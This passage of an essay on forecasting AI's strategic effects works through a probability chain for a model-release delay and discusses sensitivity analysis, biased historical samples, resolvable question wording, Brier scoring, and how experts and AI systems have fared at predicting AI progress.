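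5. *Estimate the effect on the result.* Suppose that in exercises the ministry stops 60 per cent of such attempts with the new model and 35 per cent with the old one. The difference is 0.25. Multiplied by the chance of an attempt, it gives 0.1.

6. *Allow for copying and countermeasures.* The hackers in the exercises did not adapt, but real ones might bribe an employee or break in through a supplier. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that they find no such way round in time.

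7. *Add the route by which a lead becomes permanent.* It has its own chain of events, so it needs its own estimate.

Steps 2 to 6 give

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 per cent.

On these guesses, the delay would lead to a theft that the ministry would otherwise have prevented about once in 74 cases.

For the last step, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) provides a starting estimate. It asked experts how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on projects that take a month. The median answer was 20.5 per cent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI reaches that level while the delay still matters, and a 5 per cent chance that three months decide who stays ahead for good if progress speeds up. Multiplying these by the experts' median, rounded to 20 per cent, gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.2 per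 cent.

Adding this to the 1.4 per cent would be misleading, because permanent inferiority to a rival is far worse than the loss of some files. If it is 100 times as bad, the smaller probability accounts for about 15 times as much expected harm. The argument about the delay would then depend almost entirely on the 5 per cent, for which there is the least evidence.

A government should compare both figures with the expected benefit of the delay. If three months of testing had a 3 per cent chance of finding a fault that would let hackers take the same files, the delay would protect the files better than an immediate release. This comparison leaves aside the possibility of a permanent lead.

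### Which guess matters most

When we multiply probabilities, halving any one of them halves the result, so the inputs that matter most are the ones we know least about. The table changes one input at a time, using a low and a high guess that a reasonable person might defend.

| Input | Value used | Low and high guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has no equal model during the delay | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 | 1.1% to 1.5% |
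| The ministry has the model in use first | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5% to 3.6% |
| Hackers make a serious attempt in those months | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.2% to 2.7% |
| The new model changes the result | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| The hackers find no way round it | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5% to 2.2% |

The chance of an attempt matters most, since the high guess gives a result 16 times as large as the low one. The first row matters least, although most published research is about the length of the lead. A longer lead also makes the ministry more likely to have the model in use first, but the effect is modest. Lengthening the lead from four months to nine would raise that chance from about 20 to 40 per cent and the final result from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent.

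The result is about one in 29,000 if all five guesses are low and about one in four if all five are high. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the range is so wide that a figure like 1.4 per cent means little without the guesses behind it.

Shortening the delay to one month would reduce the chance of an attempt during the delay from about 40 to 15 per cent, and the final result to about 0.5 per cent.

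The choice of outcome also affects the estimate. Wars are much rarer than serious hacking attempts. In December 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page put the chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island of Taiwan in the next six months at 1 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent for three months. If we replace the 0.4 with this figure and keep the other guesses, the chance that the delay changes the result of such a war is about one in 6,000. That is 80 times smaller than the chance of losing the files, but many people would think losing the war more than 80 times as bad.

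### Long chains and famous cases

Anyone can make a risk look small by dividing it into enough steps. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that put the chance of halving the rate of colds in America by 2040 at 7 per cent, because it saw a "tough conjunctive chain" of things that all had to succeed. That may be right, but a chain describes only one way for something to happen. For example, hackers who fail to get into a ministry's network may get the same files from one of its contractors.

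Multiplying also goes wrong when one fact affects several steps. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the new model is a very large improvement. If it is, two of the steps each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if it isn't, they each have a 15 per cent chance. On average each step then has a 30 per cent chance, and multiplying those averages gives 9 per cent. But because both steps depend on the size of the improvement, the chance that both hold is 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15²), twice as high.

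One safeguard is to estimate the final answer directly before working through the steps. If the direct estimate and the step-by-step answer differ by a factor of ten, finding out why is often more useful than either number. A second safeguard is to have several people forecast separately and take the median.

A direct estimate needs past cases, and the famous ones are a biased sample. Suppose officials claim 100 times that being first with some technology will be decisive, and they are right ten times. Historians write about all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, because the other 85 led to nothing memorable. Someone who reads all the histories will find that the claim was right in ten of 15 cases, or two-thirds of the time, when the true rate was one in ten.

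People wrote books about the tank, the Dreadnought and Ultra because they thought the subjects important, and this selection favors cases in which timing mattered. People remember the missile gap because the claim was so badly wrong, and famous failures like this one bias the sample the other way. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the share of well-known cases in which timing mattered is weak evidence of how often it matters.

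Golder and Tellis dealt with a similar problem in business history by using old magazines to find pioneers that had failed. A researcher studying technology and security could go through one year's congressional hearings and list every claim that a lead would be decisive, then find out what happened in each case. The researcher would have to make the list before looking at any outcomes. The claims that officials made about AI in 2026 would be a good place to start, since nobody yet knows which of them will become famous.

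### Writing questions that have answers

A good forecasting question specifies a measurement, a threshold, a date and the source that will settle it. The table restates some common claims this way.

| Claim | Question with a definite answer |
|---|---|
| China is about to catch up | By 31 March 2027, will Epoch AI publish a score of at least 161 on its Capabilities Index for a Chinese model? |
| The Pentagon now adopts AI at commercial speed | Will the Pentagon announce that OpenAI's next flagship model is available on GenAI.mil within 30 days of its public release? |
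| Delays help our rivals | If the American government holds back a model for at least 90 days in 2027, will a Chinese model have the best score on Epoch's index at the end of that year? |

Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated score of 161, so the question about that score tests the blogger scaling01's prediction that a Chinese equivalent will arrive in March 2027. Epoch sometimes revises its scores, so the forecaster should specify whether a later correction counts. The forecaster should also specify how the question will be resolved if Epoch stops publishing the index.

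Most of the difficulty in judging a forecast comes from unusual cases. A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is hard to classify under such a question because the model was already on sale. Whether suspending it counts as restricting a release depends on the definition, which the question writer has to choose before the event.

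Even professionals get the wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". It then reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why these are different questions. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 5 per cent to say so if it didn't. She could answer 5 per cent, the share in the likelier case, or 22 per cent, the average weighted by the chance of each case, but neither is her 20 per cent probability of rapid progress. The institute later corrected its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

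The question about holding back a model has another problem because it is conditional. If the government delays no model, nobody can score the forecast. If it does delay one, it may do so because the model is unusually dangerous or relations with China are unusually bad, and either might affect the result by itself. Forecasters might therefore expect different results with and without a delay even if they thought the delay made no difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats this as a general flaw in conditional forecasts, since people who ask for them usually want to know about causes. The best remedy is the random trial suggested earlier for military units.

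### The Brier score

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened:

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

The American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of 1948 gave no probabilities, but it called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". If we generously take this to mean a 5 per cent chance of a bomb before then, the forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, which is much better. But one bad score can be bad luck, because events with a 5 per cent chance happen one time in 20, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

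Good Judgment's article *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in March 2026. It converts the Brier score to a percentage, on which always forecasting 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. The ranking of forecasters stays the same.

Whichever scoring rule we use, a single delay can tell us little about whether the 1.4 per cent forecast was right. If the delay causes no theft, a forecast of 1.4 per cent scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001, both of which are excellent. To tell them apart, we would need something like 100 similar delays. The chance of at least one such theft among them would be about 74 per cent if the true chance for each delay was 1.4 per cent, and about 10 per cent if it was 0.1 per cent. We would also have to know which thefts the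 newer model would have prevented.

The steps are easier to score than the final result. Within a year or two, the ministry would know when the rival released an equal model, when its own staff began to use the new model and how often hackers tried to break in. If it had forecast all three badly, it would have good reason to distrust the 1.4 per cent figure, even if nobody had stolen anything.

### How well experts have predicted AI

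The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) to make predictions about AI. Most of them underestimated how fast test scores would rise.

In a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The miss looks less dramatic given a reader's comment that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

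The spring 2026 survey asked for forecasts of the longest tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best model at the time could do tasks of an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

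In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual results on four AI tests, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the true figure was 10,000.

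Neither the individual forecasters in that contest nor the group's median did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than the typical forecaster. A forecast of the lead in AI should therefore start from the trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. The institute also found that accuracy on these short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so a good record of predicting test scores doesn't prove good judgment about permanent dominance.

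Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in a wider set of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But Todd thinks his own estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were also close on most tests, though too low on a test of hacking ability.

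If experts underestimate American and Chinese progress equally, they may still be right about the gap between the two, but they will overestimate how long a particular model stays unmatched. A rival 12 points behind would take 12 months to match it at one point a month, but only eight at a point and a half. Forecasters who were too cautious about test scores were about right on the wider economy, so their record gives no reason to raise estimates of how quickly armies adopt models or how much difference the models make.

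AI systems can now make many of these forecasts cheaply. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on its test. The comparison is uncertain because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin so small that it could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier.

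A ministry could therefore ask an AI system when China will match a given model or when the Pentagon will approve a supplier, and expect a reasonable answer. It should be more careful with conditional questions, such as what a three-month delay would change. When the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted a year later thought that AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.
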